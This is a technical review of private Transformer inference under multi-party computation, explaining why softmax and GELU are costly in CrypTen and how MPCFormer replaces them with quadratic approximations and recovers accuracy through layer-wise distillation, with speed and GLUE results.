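# Redesigning Transformers for Multi-Party Computation: MPCFormer, PrivFormer and Related Work

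## What makes a Transformer expensive under multi-party computation?

Multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography in which several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. In machine learning, it allows private inference, in which a user gets a model's answer without revealing the input to the model's owner, and the owner doesn't reveal the weights to the user. Ordinary cloud services don't offer this protection. *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the code generator GitHub Copilot, where either users reveal their code to the provider or the provider releases weights it regards as a business secret.

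The Transformer, the neural-network architecture behind BERT, GPT and most other language models, runs slowly under MPC. In 2022, a model that answered in under a second on ordinary hardware took about a minute under MPC. Most of that minute went on two functions, softmax and GELU, which take almost no time in ordinary computation. Designs such as MPCFormer and PrivFormer therefore replace the slow functions with faster ones and retrain the network to tolerate the change. Softmax and GELU are slow under MPC because of how it handles numbers.

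### The parties and what they may learn

A client holds the input, say a sentence, and a model owner holds the weights. In the simplest setting, which Li and colleagues describe, these two run the protocol between themselves. Other systems have separate servers do the computation. In *SecFormer* (2024), a later system for the same task, the client and the owner each split their data into two pieces and send one piece to each of two computing servers. The servers run the model together and return their pieces of the answer to the client, who alone combines them. A third server only supplies random numbers that the other two need.

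Cryptographers call such a helper a trusted dealer or trusted third party. CrypTen, the software used for most of the measurements below, relies on one. Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) built it at Facebook AI Research as a library with an interface like that of the machine-learning framework PyTorch. It works with any number of parties and keeps the data private even if all but one of the computing parties pool what they see, provided that they all follow the protocol.

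That proviso describes a semi-honest adversary, a party that follows the protocol but tries to infer what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may also deviate from the protocol, such as by sending false values, and protecting against this requires extra machinery. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and found that most assume semi-honest parties. Malicious security is possible for full-size Transformers, however. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that their system Mosformer provides it and runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, excluding preparation time.

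The number of parties matters too. A helper that does not collude with the others reduces the work needed to compute the most demanding functions, so two systems with the same running time may offer quite different security guarantees, as Das and colleagues point out. A system that protects both the input and the weights can still leak the length of the input or the number of tokens it produces.

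### Arithmetic on shares

Additive secret sharing splits a number x into two shares that add up to x. One party holds a random number r and the other holds x − r. All arithmetic is modulo a large number Q, which is 2^64 for CrypTen's 64-bit integers. Because r is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to Q − 1, either share alone looks random.

The parties can add numbers in this form without exchanging messages. In a small example from Li and colleagues, party 1 contributes x = 1 and party 2 contributes y = 2. The shares of x are −3 and 4, and the shares of y are 50 and −48. Party 1 adds −3 and 50 to get 47, and party 2 adds 4 and −48 to get −44. These results are shares of the sum, 3, which the parties do have to exchange messages to reveal.

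Shares are whole numbers, but neural networks work with fractions, so CrypTen uses fixed-point numbers. It multiplies each value by 2^16 and rounds, which turns 1.5 into 98,304. Multiplying two such numbers applies the factor 2^16 twice, so the parties have to divide by 2^16 after every multiplication. With two parties, each can simply divide its own share. *Supplemental Material for CrypTen* shows that this fails only when the shares wrap around Q, which is very unlikely with two parties but rapidly becomes more likely as the number of parties grows. Fixed-point numbers also have limited range and precision, which causes problems in softmax.

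Multiplication is harder. Written out in shares, the product xy contains terms such as x₁y₂ that neither party can compute alone, because each holds only one of the factors. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses three random numbers a, b and c with c = ab. The dealer hands these out in shares before the input arrives. (The parties can also generate the triple between themselves, at more expense.) Suppose x = 6, y = 7, a = 2, b = 5 and c = 10. The parties compute shares of ε = x − a and δ = y − b, exchange them, and so both learn that ε = 4 and δ = 2. The product is then c + εb + δa + εδ = 10 + 20 + 4 + 8 = 42. In shares, the calculation could run like this:

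| Quantity | Party 1 | Party 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| a | 7 | −5 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| c | −6 | 16 | 10 |
| ε = x − a (both learn the sum) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| δ = y − b (both learn the sum) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| c + εb + δa, plus εδ for party 1 only | 20 | 22 | 42 |

Learning ε reveals nothing about x to either party, since a is random and each party holds only a share of it. Anyone who knew a could compute x from ε, which is why the dealer must not collude. The exchange takes a message in each direction, and neither party can continue until the other's message arrives. This exchange is called a round, and it takes at least as long as the network delay.

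One round can carry many multiplications, as long as none of them depends on the result of another. The same method works for whole matrices, with a random matrix triple in place of the three numbers, so a matrix product of any size takes one round. This suits neural networks, because most of their arithmetic consists of matrix products. Functions are harder to handle when they require a long chain of multiplications, each using the previous result, or a test of which of two hidden numbers is larger.

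### What a Transformer layer asks for

A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table turns each token into a vector. BERT-base, the model that most of this research measures, has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and 110 million parameters. In every layer, matrix products turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query and another's key scores how much the first token should draw on the second. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, which the layer uses to average the value vectors. BERT-base does this in 12 parallel "heads" per layer.

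The feed-forward layer that follows widens each vector to 3,072 entries with a matrix product, applies the activation function GELU to every entry, and shrinks the vector back to 768. LayerNorm rescales the vectors to a standard mean and spread after attention and again after the feed-forward layer, which requires dividing by a square root.

For scores x₁ to xₙ with maximum m, the usual formula for softmax is

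softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ − m) / (e^(x₁ − m) + … + e^(xₙ − m)).

Softmax needs a maximum, an exponential and a division. Subtracting the maximum, m, does not change the result mathematically, but without it the exponential of a large score would overflow. GELU is x/2 · (1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the Gaussian error function, which has no simple formula in terms of additions and multiplications.

*SecFormer* lists what each operation costs in CrypTen. With CrypTen's default settings for the number of steps, the figures are as follows.

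| Operation | Rounds | Bits exchanged | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 0 | each party adds its own shares |
| Multiplication | 1 | 256 | Beaver triple |
| Product of two n × n matrices | 1 | 256n² | Beaver triple of matrices |
| Comparison | 7 | 3,456 | convert to bits, read the sign |
| Exponential | 8 | 1,024 | eight squarings |
| Inverse square root | 18 | 6,400 | three Newton steps |
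| Division | 36 | 10,368 | ten Newton steps |

Comparison is slow because no party can tell a number's sign from its own additive share. The parties have to convert the additive shares into shares of individual bits and add these with a binary adder. For 64-bit numbers this takes log₂ 64 = 6 rounds, and converting the sign bit back takes one more. The parties approximate the exponential e^x as (1 + x/256)^256, which takes eight squarings in a row. For division, CrypTen computes 1/x by Newton's method, starting from a guess y and repeatedly replacing it with y(2 − xy). Each step takes two rounds, so the ten steps take 20 of the 36 rounds. Almost all of the other 16 are used for the starting guess, which itself contains an exponential, and for a comparison that handles the sign.

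To find the maximum of many numbers, the protocol compares them in pairs, keeps the larger of each pair, and repeats. With 512 tokens this takes nine stages, since 2⁹ = 512, and at seven rounds per stage, 63 rounds. The exponential and the division bring one softmax to 107 rounds, not counting the multiplications that select the larger number in each pair. All heads and all tokens in a layer can share these rounds, but the 12 layers have to run one after another. Kei and Chow (2025), in *SHAFT*, identify the growth in rounds with input length as a weakness of existing softmax protocols. CrypTen can also compare every pair of numbers at once, which keeps the number of rounds constant, but the number of comparisons then grows with the square of the length.

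Replacing the maximum subtracted in softmax with a number that is easier to compute is difficult, as Wang, Suh and colleagues explain in *Characterization of MPC-based Private Inference for Transformer-based Models* (2022). CrypTen's exponential has an error below 10% only for inputs between −8 and 8, and its reciprocal only for inputs up to about 85. If the number subtracted is too large, all the exponentials round to zero, and if it is too small, their sum falls outside the range where the division works. Subtracting the true maximum avoids both problems because it makes the largest exponential exactly 1.

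GELU also has a range problem. CrypTen approximates the erf in GELU by a power series up to x^17, which takes many multiplications and is accurate only near zero. According to *SecFormer*, the mean error of the resulting GELU is 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1 but more than 30,000 for inputs between −5 and 5.

### Where the time goes in BERT-base

Li and colleagues ran BERT-base on a 512-token input in CrypTen, using two cloud machines with one V100 GPU each and a 10-gigabit connection between them. The run took 59.0 seconds, compared with less than one second without MPC.

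| Part of the model | Data exchanged | Communication | Computation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.3 GB | 34.1 s | 5.9 s | 40.0 s |
| GELU | 14.8 GB | 9.6 s | 1.4 s | 11.0 s |
| Matrix products | 3.5 GB | 2.5 s | 5.0 s | 7.5 s |
| Everything else | not given | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Whole run | | 46.5 s | 12.5 s | 59.0 s |

Softmax and GELU together take 86% of the running time. Matrix products, which dominate ordinary inference, take 13%, and they are the only large item that spends more time on computation than on communication. The number of arithmetic operations, which is normally used to estimate a neural network's speed, is therefore a poor predictor of running time under multi-party computation.

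The number of function calls helps explain the gigabytes of communication. With 512 tokens, each head computes 512 × 512 scores, so 12 heads in each of 12 layers compute about 37.7 million, and each score goes through the tournament and an exponential. GELU is applied to 512 × 3,072 entries in each of the 12 layers, or about 18.9 million in total. The number of scores grows with the square of the input length, while the number of GELU entries grows linearly, so softmax accounts for an even larger share of the communication on longer inputs.

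*SecFormer* reports a broadly similar measurement of 71.1 seconds for the same model and input length in CrypTen, with 37.3 seconds for softmax and 16.5 for GELU. Softmax again exchanges 50.3 GB, but GELU exchanges 28.7 GB, nearly twice the earlier figure. The two measurements differ more on LayerNorm, which takes 6.6 seconds in *SecFormer*, while Li and colleagues report only half a second for everything outside their three main items. LayerNorm exchanges just 0.5 GB in the *SecFormer* run, less than a seventh of what the matrix products need in Li and colleagues' table, so most of its time probably comes from the long chain of small steps in the square root and the division.

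Both runs date from 2024 or earlier and used fast connections. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) reports times for an optimised version of CrypTen running BERT-base with 128 tokens. Inference took 5 to 9 seconds on a local network (LAN) and 183 to 243 seconds on a wide-area network (WAN). The network times were calculated from measured rounds and message sizes, not measured over real long-distance links. On the two fastest networks, both with a bandwidth of 50 GB per second, the online part of the run takes 5.2 seconds with a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds and 182 seconds with one of 70 milliseconds, and practically all of the difference is time spent waiting for messages to arrive.

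The WAN is arguably the realistic case, because MPC protects nobody if one company controls both servers, and Huang and colleagues doubt that machines in the same building can count as independent. Processing 128 inputs together raises throughput on the fast WAN 51-fold because they share communication rounds, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a single answer. Cloud providers charge for the volume of data, not the number of messages. A replacement for softmax should ideally reduce both the number of rounds and the amount of data sent.

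### The 2021 study and the embedding table

Before Li and colleagues, Wang, Suh and colleagues had also found that softmax took the most time. In their 2021 paper, *Characterizing and Improving MPC-based Private Inference for Transformer-based Models*, they used CrypTen to run a Transformer with 12 layers and vectors of length 1,024 on two machines in the same rack. Its activation function was ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so needs a comparison. With 128 tokens, the whole model ran 12 times slower than on a single graphics processor without MPC. Matrix products were only 3.5 times slower, but softmax was 465 times slower and ReLU 1,372 times. Softmax took 40% of the time and the activations 28%. With 1,024 tokens, softmax took 85% of the time and the whole model was 316 times slower.

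The slowdown ratios for individual functions are less reliable than the times under MPC. The 2022 version of the study gives timings in seconds for a similar model, and they imply that MPC slows softmax by a factor of more than 40,000, because softmax takes less than a thousandth of a second without MPC. Under MPC, it takes 28.9 of the total 58.0 seconds.

To find out which part of softmax was responsible, Wang and colleagues timed it without the maximum, and it ran nine times faster on GPUs. In the 2022 version, the maximum takes up to 88% of softmax's running time, which would be over two fifths of the whole run. Its share is smaller today. In the optimised CrypTen that Huang and colleagues tested on 128-token inputs, the maximum accounts for under 20% of the total overhead for a single input and under 10% for a large batch. It still makes the overhead grow faster as inputs get longer.

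Another experiment in the 2022 study tested how much of the expense comes from keeping the weights secret by making them public and keeping only the input private. The time for linear operations in VGG19, an image-recognition network, fell from 3.4 seconds to almost nothing, but the Transformer's total time fell by only about 6%. The Transformer's queries, keys, and inputs to softmax and the activation functions all depend on the user's input, so they must stay in shares even when the weights are public.

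The study also found that embedding lookups are slow under MPC, a problem that has little to do with softmax. A lookup normally reads one row of the embedding table from memory. Under MPC this reveals the input even if the table is encrypted, because a server that sees which row is read knows which token the user typed. The safe alternative is to represent the token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and multiply it by the entire table, so that the servers touch every row each time. The table in the study had 250,002 rows of 1,024 numbers. In the 2022 timings, 32 lookups took 6.4 seconds and 1,024 lookups took 11.8 seconds, a fifth of the whole run.

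Wang and colleagues tried to speed up embedding lookups with tensor-train decomposition, which approximates one large table by a product of several small ones. With three small tables at the mildest compression they tested, 32 lookups ran about 20 times faster and 512 lookups 3.6 times faster, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 12.8 to 14.04. The 2021 version had reported a 2.9-fold speedup for 32 lookups and a slowdown for 512 in the same setting, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Later work has mostly not addressed the problem. In line with earlier systems, Huang and colleagues do not treat the embedding as a major bottleneck, and they set large private tables aside as a separate challenge.

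### Changing the model or changing the protocol

One way to make a Transformer faster under multi-party computation is to replace the slow functions. MPCFormer, for instance, replaces both GELU and softmax with quadratic formulas, which removes the error function, the exponential and the maximum, though a division remains. Another way is to apply softmax to fewer numbers. Wang and colleagues timed Linformer and Nyströmformer, two variants of attention that first shorten or summarise the list of tokens, and found that softmax ran 3.8 and 7 times faster, respectively. They did not measure the effect on accuracy.

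The difficulty with this approach is accuracy. A network trained with one function usually gives poor answers when another replaces it, so the owner has to train it again. Owners of BERT-type models already do a mild form of this called fine-tuning, in which they take a network trained on a large body of general text and train it further on a small set of examples for one task. After a drastic change of functions, those few examples may not be enough. Knowledge distillation gets more out of them by training the altered network, the student, to match the outputs and internal states of the original network, the teacher. Most of these papers measure the remaining accuracy on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its training sets range from about 2,500 to 393,000 examples, and the unaltered BERT-base averages 82.8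 out of 100 on the version that Li and colleagues use.

The other approach is to keep the trained model unchanged and compute its functions more efficiently under MPC. Kei and Chow do this with new protocols for softmax and GELU. The owner does not have to retrain the model, but every softmax must still be computed for every input. Some systems combine the two approaches. *SecFormer*, for example, replaces softmax, as MPCFormer does, but keeps GELU and introduces a faster protocol for it.

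## How does MPCFormer replace softmax and GELU and then recover accuracy?

MPCFormer converts a Transformer that its owner has already fine-tuned for a task. Li and colleagues released it as a preprint in November 2022 and presented it at ICLR in 2023. The owner supplies the trained model, the task's training data and a choice of replacement functions. In the first stage, the owner puts the replacements into the network, which makes it fast under MPC but sharply reduces its accuracy. In the second stage, the owner trains the modified network to imitate the original. Both stages run on the owner's machines without cryptography, and only the finished network runs under MPC. MPCFormer doesn't change the MPC protocol, so its privacy guarantee is that of the underlying system, which was CrypTen in the experiments.

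### Quad in place of GELU

Every multiplication of hidden numbers costs a round, so the cheapest function that is not a straight line is a quadratic, which needs a single squaring. MPCFormer uses

Quad(x) = 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5.

The formula comes from *Faster CryptoNets* (2018), in which Chou, Beal and colleagues ran image-recognition networks under homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Multiplying an encrypted number by a power of two takes especially little computation in their scheme, so they looked for quadratics with power-of-two coefficients that stay close to common activation functions. Their quadratic for ReLU, 0.125x² + 0.5x + 0.25, stays within 0.25 of the true value for inputs between −4 and 4. GELU is roughly a smoothed ReLU, and Li and colleagues reused this formula for it unchanged.

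In MPCFormer the last two coefficients are swapped, probably through a copying mistake. The two formulas still describe the same parabola in different positions, since Quad(x + 1) equals the 2018 formula plus 0.625. The matrix products before and after the activation each add trainable constants, which can offset both shifts. A retrained network can therefore compute the same things with either version, though Quad gives it a worse starting point.

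| x | GELU | Quad | 2018 formula for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 15.5 | 17.75 |
| −10 | 0.00 | 10.5 | 7.75 |

Quad approximates GELU tolerably for small positive inputs but is far off elsewhere. GELU stays close to zero for negative inputs, whereas Quad never falls below 0.375 and is larger at −10 than GELU is at +10.

### 2ReLU and 2Quad in place of softmax

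For softmax, Li and colleagues tested two replacements. Both keep the division that makes the weights sum to one, and both drop the exponential and the search for the maximum:

2ReLU(x)ᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) / (ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ))

2Quad(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ + c)² / ((x₁ + c)² + … + (xₙ + c)²)

2ReLU is the older of the two replacements. Keller and Sun (2026), in *On MPC-friendly Softmax*, trace it to Mohassel and Zhang, who proposed it in 2017 for secure computation. Later systems used it to approximate gradients during training. In those uses, softmax is at the end of the network and turns its output into probabilities, so it runs once per input. MPCFormer puts the replacement inside attention, where BERT-base processes 37.7 million scores for a 512-token input. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) still uses 2ReLU in attention, combining it with plain ReLU in the encoder of a system that privately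 chooses which language model should handle a query.

Each ReLU in 2ReLU requires a comparison, which takes seven rounds and 3,456 bits in CrypTen. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with a square, which takes one round and 128 bits. By CrypTen's figures, a softmax over 512 tokens needs 107 rounds, 2ReLU needs 44 and 2Quad needs 37. Division accounts for 36 of the rounds in every case, so 2Quad's advantage over 2ReLU is mostly that it sends less data. *CryptPEFT* (2025) reports the same pattern from measurements on a small add-on module for Transformers, finding that MPCFormer's functions reduced bandwidth but still needed many rounds. This is a weakness on a wide-area network, where each round can take tens of milliseconds.

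With c = 5, the value that Li and colleagues used, the three functions give these weights for scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Score | Softmax | 2ReLU | 2Quad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.667 | 0.445 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.227 |

2Quad keeps the order of the three tokens but spreads the attention much more evenly than softmax does. It preserves order only for scores above −5, because (x + 5)² reaches zero at −5 and rises again below that. A score of −12 therefore gives (−7)² = 49, the same as a score of 2. If a fourth token with a score of −12 joins the three above, 2Quad gives it a weight of 0.308, the same as the highest-scoring token, while softmax gives it less than a millionth.

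Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, unlike 2Quad. Adding 10 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged but flattens the 2Quad weights to 0.375, 0.332 and 0.292. 2Quad also needs much larger scores to concentrate weight on a single token. To put 99% of the weight on one token out of 512 when the other scores are all 0, softmax needs a score of about 11 and 2Quad needs about 1,120. The alternative is for the scores of irrelevant tokens to be close to −5, the only score that gets no weight. An unmodified BERT wasn't trained to produce such scores, so it can't simply run with 2Quad in place of softmax.

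Li and colleagues did not derive the value of c. They report in an appendix that they tried 5 and it "worked pretty well", and take this as a sign that the choice is flexible. They don't give results for other values. According to the review *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), a later variant called Power-Softmax removes the constant, raising each score to a positive even power and dividing by the sum of these powers.

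The same appendix describes a problem with masking tokens under 2Quad. Software usually pads short inputs with empty tokens up to a fixed length and must keep the network from attending to them. HuggingFace's library, which Li and colleagues used, adds minus infinity (in practice a very large negative number) to the scores of the empty tokens, so the exponential in softmax makes their weights zero. 2Quad squares the scores instead, which turns the large negative number into an enormous positive one and gives the padding practically all the attention. The solution is to leave the scores unchanged and multiply each squared term by 1 for a real token and 0 for an empty one, in both the numerator and the sum in the denominator.

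### Why ordinary fine-tuning fails after the swap

Fine-tuning the network again on the task with the new functions in place may not recover the lost accuracy. Chou and colleagues trained image networks with their quadratics in this way. On handwritten digits, test accuracy was 99.13% with ReLU and 99.09% with its quadratic approximation. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs, accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 76.0% in a network with eight convolutional layers.

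Quadratics make training unstable. Training adjusts the weights by sending an error signal backwards through the network, and each activation function multiplies the signal by its slope. GELU's slope never goes much above 1. Quad's slope is 0.25x + 0.25, which is 2.75 at x = 10 and keeps growing. In a plain stack of twelve layers, a slope of 2.75 at each layer would multiply the signal by about 187,000. A Transformer's LayerNorm and the connections that bypass each layer dampen the effect, but Li and colleagues still name exploding gradients as one of two causes of the accuracy loss. Chou and colleagues had seen the same problem with the plain square function, x², and doubted that limiting the size of the gradients, as others had done, would work in deeper networks.

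The other cause is a shortage of data. BERT's weights were trained with GELU and softmax, and MPCFormer assumes that the owner has only the task's examples to adapt them. One label per example provides very little information for readjusting 110 million parameters.

Poor training settings don't seem to explain the low accuracy. Li and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, up to 200 passes over the data, on STS-B, a GLUE task in which the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached a correlation of about 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.89 for the original BERT-base. With BERT-large, which has twice as many layers, the best correlation was 0.08.

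### Matching the teacher layer by layer

MPCFormer's second stage is knowledge distillation, which replaces the labels with a much richer target. Teacher and student process the same training sentence, and the training reduces the difference between them in four places:

1. the vectors that the embedding table supplies;
2. every layer's attention matrices;
3. the token vectors that every layer passes on, known as hidden states;
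4. the network's predictions.

In all four places the loss is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Training runs in two phases. The first covers the embeddings and all the Transformer layers. With E for embeddings, A for attention matrices, H for hidden states, and S and T for student and teacher, it minimises a loss of the form

MSE(E_S, E_T) + Σ over layers [MSE(A_S, A_T) + MSE(H_S, H_T)].

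Only then does the second phase train the student to match the teacher's predictions. None of these losses uses the labels of the task.

This addresses both causes of the failure. Each layer has its own target, so its error signal doesn't have to travel back from the end of the network through every quadratic in between. Each input also provides far more to learn from. For a 128-token input, the hidden states of one layer alone contain 128 × 768 = 98,304 numbers to match, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has one label.

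MPCFormer's distillation method comes from *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019), which used it to shrink BERT. TinyBERT's students had fewer layers than their teacher and usually shorter vectors, so Jiao and colleagues had to choose which teacher layer each student layer should copy and had to learn a conversion between vector lengths. MPCFormer needs neither step because its student has the same shape as its teacher. Jiao and colleagues also distilled on a large general text corpus first and then enlarged the task data by swapping words, while MPCFormer uses only the task data. For the predictions, *TinyBERT* used a cross-entropy loss, which compares probabilities, whereas MPCFormer reports using squared error throughout.

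"Attention matrix" can mean either the scores before softmax or the weights after it. Jiao and colleagues use the term for the scores, and they found that matching scores led to faster training and better results than matching weights. If MPCFormer also matches scores, a student can copy the teacher's scores perfectly and still have different attention weights, because 2Quad converts scores to weights differently than softmax does. The hidden-state loss would then have to compensate for the difference.

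The student also starts from the teacher's weights instead of random ones, which is possible because the two networks differ only in the functions that were replaced. Li and colleagues ran the first phase of training for 5 to 50 passes over the data, with 5 on the largest tasks and 50 on three of the smaller ones, and ran the second phase for 5. They deliberately did little tuning so that others could expect similar results without it. An owner with several tasks has to repeat the whole process for each one.

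### Speed and accuracy on IMDb

The main experiments compare MPCFormer with two baselines that use the same replacement functions and so run at the same speed. One baseline starts from the teacher's weights and the other from random weights, and both train on the labels without distillation. Li and colleagues measured running times in CrypTen, on the same pair of V100 machines they used for their breakdown of BERT-base. They trained and evaluated the models in HuggingFace's library, so the accuracies probably don't include rounding errors from fixed-point arithmetic.

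The first dataset is IMDb, a collection of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. BERT-base gets 94.1% right. With Quad and 2Quad, it runs 5.26 times faster and, after distillation, gets 93.9% right. The following table gives the results for every combination of functions and the average over three GLUE tasks (QNLI, CoLA and RTE). "Fine-tuned" means trained on the labels, starting from the teacher's weights.

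| Functions | IMDb speed-up | IMDb fine-tuned | IMDb distilled | GLUE speed-up | GLUE fine-tuned | GLUE distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU + softmax (original) | 1 | 94.1 | – | 1 | 73.1 | – |
| Quad + softmax | 1.24 | 87.5 | 94.0 | 1.13 | 43.0 | 72.6 |
| GELU + 2ReLU | 1.76 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 1.40 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| GELU + 2Quad | 2.65 | 90.6 | 94.0 | 1.55 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Quad + 2ReLU | 2.61 | 86.8 | 94.0 | 1.93 | 48.2 | 69.8 |
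| Quad + 2Quad | 5.26 | 87.3 | 93.9 | 2.20 | 40.8 | 68.4 |

IMDb is a forgiving test. A network with Quad and 2Quad still reaches 87.8% when trained from random weights without distillation, so much of the task doesn't depend on BERT's pretraining. The GLUE results are more informative. Without distillation, replacing only GELU with Quad lowers the score by 30 points, while replacing only softmax with 2Quad lowers it by 3.4, even though 2Quad is the more unusual function. After distillation the order reverses, with a loss of half a point for Quad and 2.1 points for 2Quad. Using both lowers the score by 4.7 points, more than the sum of their separate losses.

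The speed-ups also reinforce each other. On IMDb, replacing GELU alone makes the model 1.24 times faster and replacing softmax alone makes it 2.65 times faster, but replacing both makes it 5.26 times faster. Softmax takes 40 of the 59 seconds for a 512-token input and GELU takes 11, so whichever one remains limits the gain from replacing the other. With both replaced, the run takes about 11 seconds, 7.5 of which are spent on matrix products that MPCFormer doesn't change.

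*SecFormer* reports an independent test of the same redesign with 512 tokens. The activation function's time fell from 16.5 to 0.35 seconds and softmax's from 37.3 to 3.1, which supports the main claim. But the whole model ran only 3.8 times faster, in 18.6 seconds instead of 71.1. LayerNorm, which is much slower in *SecFormer*'s measurements than in those of Li and colleagues, took 6.5 of those 18.6 seconds. The headline speedup of 5.3 times therefore depends a good deal on how fast the rest of the system is.

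The gains on GLUE are less than half as large as on IMDb because the inputs are shorter. Li and colleagues used 128 tokens for GLUE and 512 for IMDb. Softmax takes a smaller share of the time on shorter inputs, so replacing it helps less, and LayerNorm and division need the same number of communication rounds regardless of input length.

### What the GLUE average conceals

On all eight GLUE tasks, Li and colleagues report an average score of 82.8 for the original BERT-base, 81.1 with Quad and 2ReLU, and 80.3 with Quad and 2Quad. The claims that MPCFormer keeps 98% or 97% of BERT's performance come from these averages. Without distillation, the Quad and 2Quad network averages 60.9.

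| Task | Training examples | Original | Quad + 2ReLU | Quad + 2Quad | Quad + 2Quad, no distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 70.6 |
| QQP | 363,000 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 69.8 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 57.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 0 |
| STS-B | 5,700 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 36.1 |
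| MRPC | 3,500 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 81.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 69.7 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 52.7 |
| Reported average | | 82.8 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 60.9 |
| Speed-up | | 1 | 1.93 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

(MNLI has two test sets. The table shows the first, and the second gives nearly the same scores.)

With Quad and 2Quad, the losses vary widely by task. The two largest tasks lose nothing, while STS-B (sentence similarity) loses 8.8 points, CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) loses 5.2, and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) loses 4.8. These three tasks account for more than four fifths of the total loss. STS-B also accounts for most of the difference between the two versions of the redesign. For an owner who cares about sentence similarity, going from 1.93 to 2.2 times the original speed would mean losing 5.4 points, which seems like a poor tradeoff.

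The original model's eight scores average 83.1, not the reported 82.8, so the true losses are slightly larger than the reported averages suggest, at about 2.0 and 2.8 points. The 82.8 figure equals the average over the two MNLI sets, QNLI and RTE, the selection that Li and colleagues use for larger models, so it may have been taken from there by mistake.

The last column shows that the network fine-tuned without distillation learned nothing useful on three tasks. It scores 52.7 on RTE, 81.2 on MRPC and 0 on CoLA, exactly the scores of a model that gives the same answer to every question. The MRPC score looks respectable because F1 gives a high score to a model that always answers yes when most of the correct answers are yes.

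### RoBERTa-base and BERT-large

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 24-layer BERT-large and with RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT that scores higher on most tasks. For RoBERTa-base they used Quad and 2Quad. With distillation, the model ran 2.1 times as fast, and its average score over the two MNLI sets, QNLI and RTE fell from 85.8 to 84.5. RTE again fell the most, from 76.5 to 72.2. Without distillation, the average fell to 70.0.

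For BERT-large on GLUE, MPCFormer switched to 2ReLU. The average over the same tests fell from 85.3 to 84.6 at twice the speed, a smaller drop than BERT-base has on that selection. On IMDb, BERT-large went from 95.0% to 94.5% and ran 5.9 times faster. With plain fine-tuning, a better starting model made the outcome worse. On the GLUE selection, fine-tuning from the teacher's weights gave 68.5 with BERT-base and 43.5 with BERT-large. On IMDb, the fine-tuned BERT-large scored 50.0%, which is chance level, while the same network started from random weights reached 87.1%.

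It is less clear whether the method scales to larger models in general. The results for RoBERTa-base and BERT-large leave out CoLA and STS-B, the two tasks on which BERT-base lost the most. The change to 2ReLU is another reason for doubt. *SecFormer* attributes the change to accuracy, and in its own test, BERT-large with Quad and 2Quad averaged 56.1 on five tasks, compared with 82.1 for the original model.

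### Starting weights, amount of data and robustness

To find out how much the teacher's weights contribute, Li and colleagues also distilled a student that started from random weights, with ten times as many passes over the data. The random start made little difference on the larger tasks. Both students scored 90.6 on QNLI, and SST-2 fell only from 92.0 to 90.0. Scores fell much further on the small tasks, from 80.8 to 60.0 on STS-B, from 64.9 to 58.5 on RTE, and from 88.7 to 81.2 on MRPC, where 81.2 is the score for always giving the same answer. Distillation makes good use of scarce data, but a few thousand examples aren't enough for it to recover what BERT learned in pretraining.

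A student that starts from the teacher's weights needs very few training examples. About 5% of the training data for RTE and MRPC, and 2% for SST-2 and QNLI, produced students nearly as good as those trained on the full sets. For RTE, that is roughly 125 sentence pairs. The teacher has already learned the task, so the student only has to learn to reproduce its behaviour with the replacement functions. If 125 pairs do almost as well as 2,500, a few thousand more would probably not recover the nearly five points lost on RTE, and the cause may lie in the functions themselves. Li and colleagues did not run this test on CoLA or STS-B.

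A steep function like Quad might also make a network easier to fool, since a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Li and colleagues tested this with automated attacks that alter a text slightly until the model gets it wrong. Success rates changed little after the redesign, rising from 88% to 91% for BERT-Attack and falling from 55% to 51% for HotFlip.

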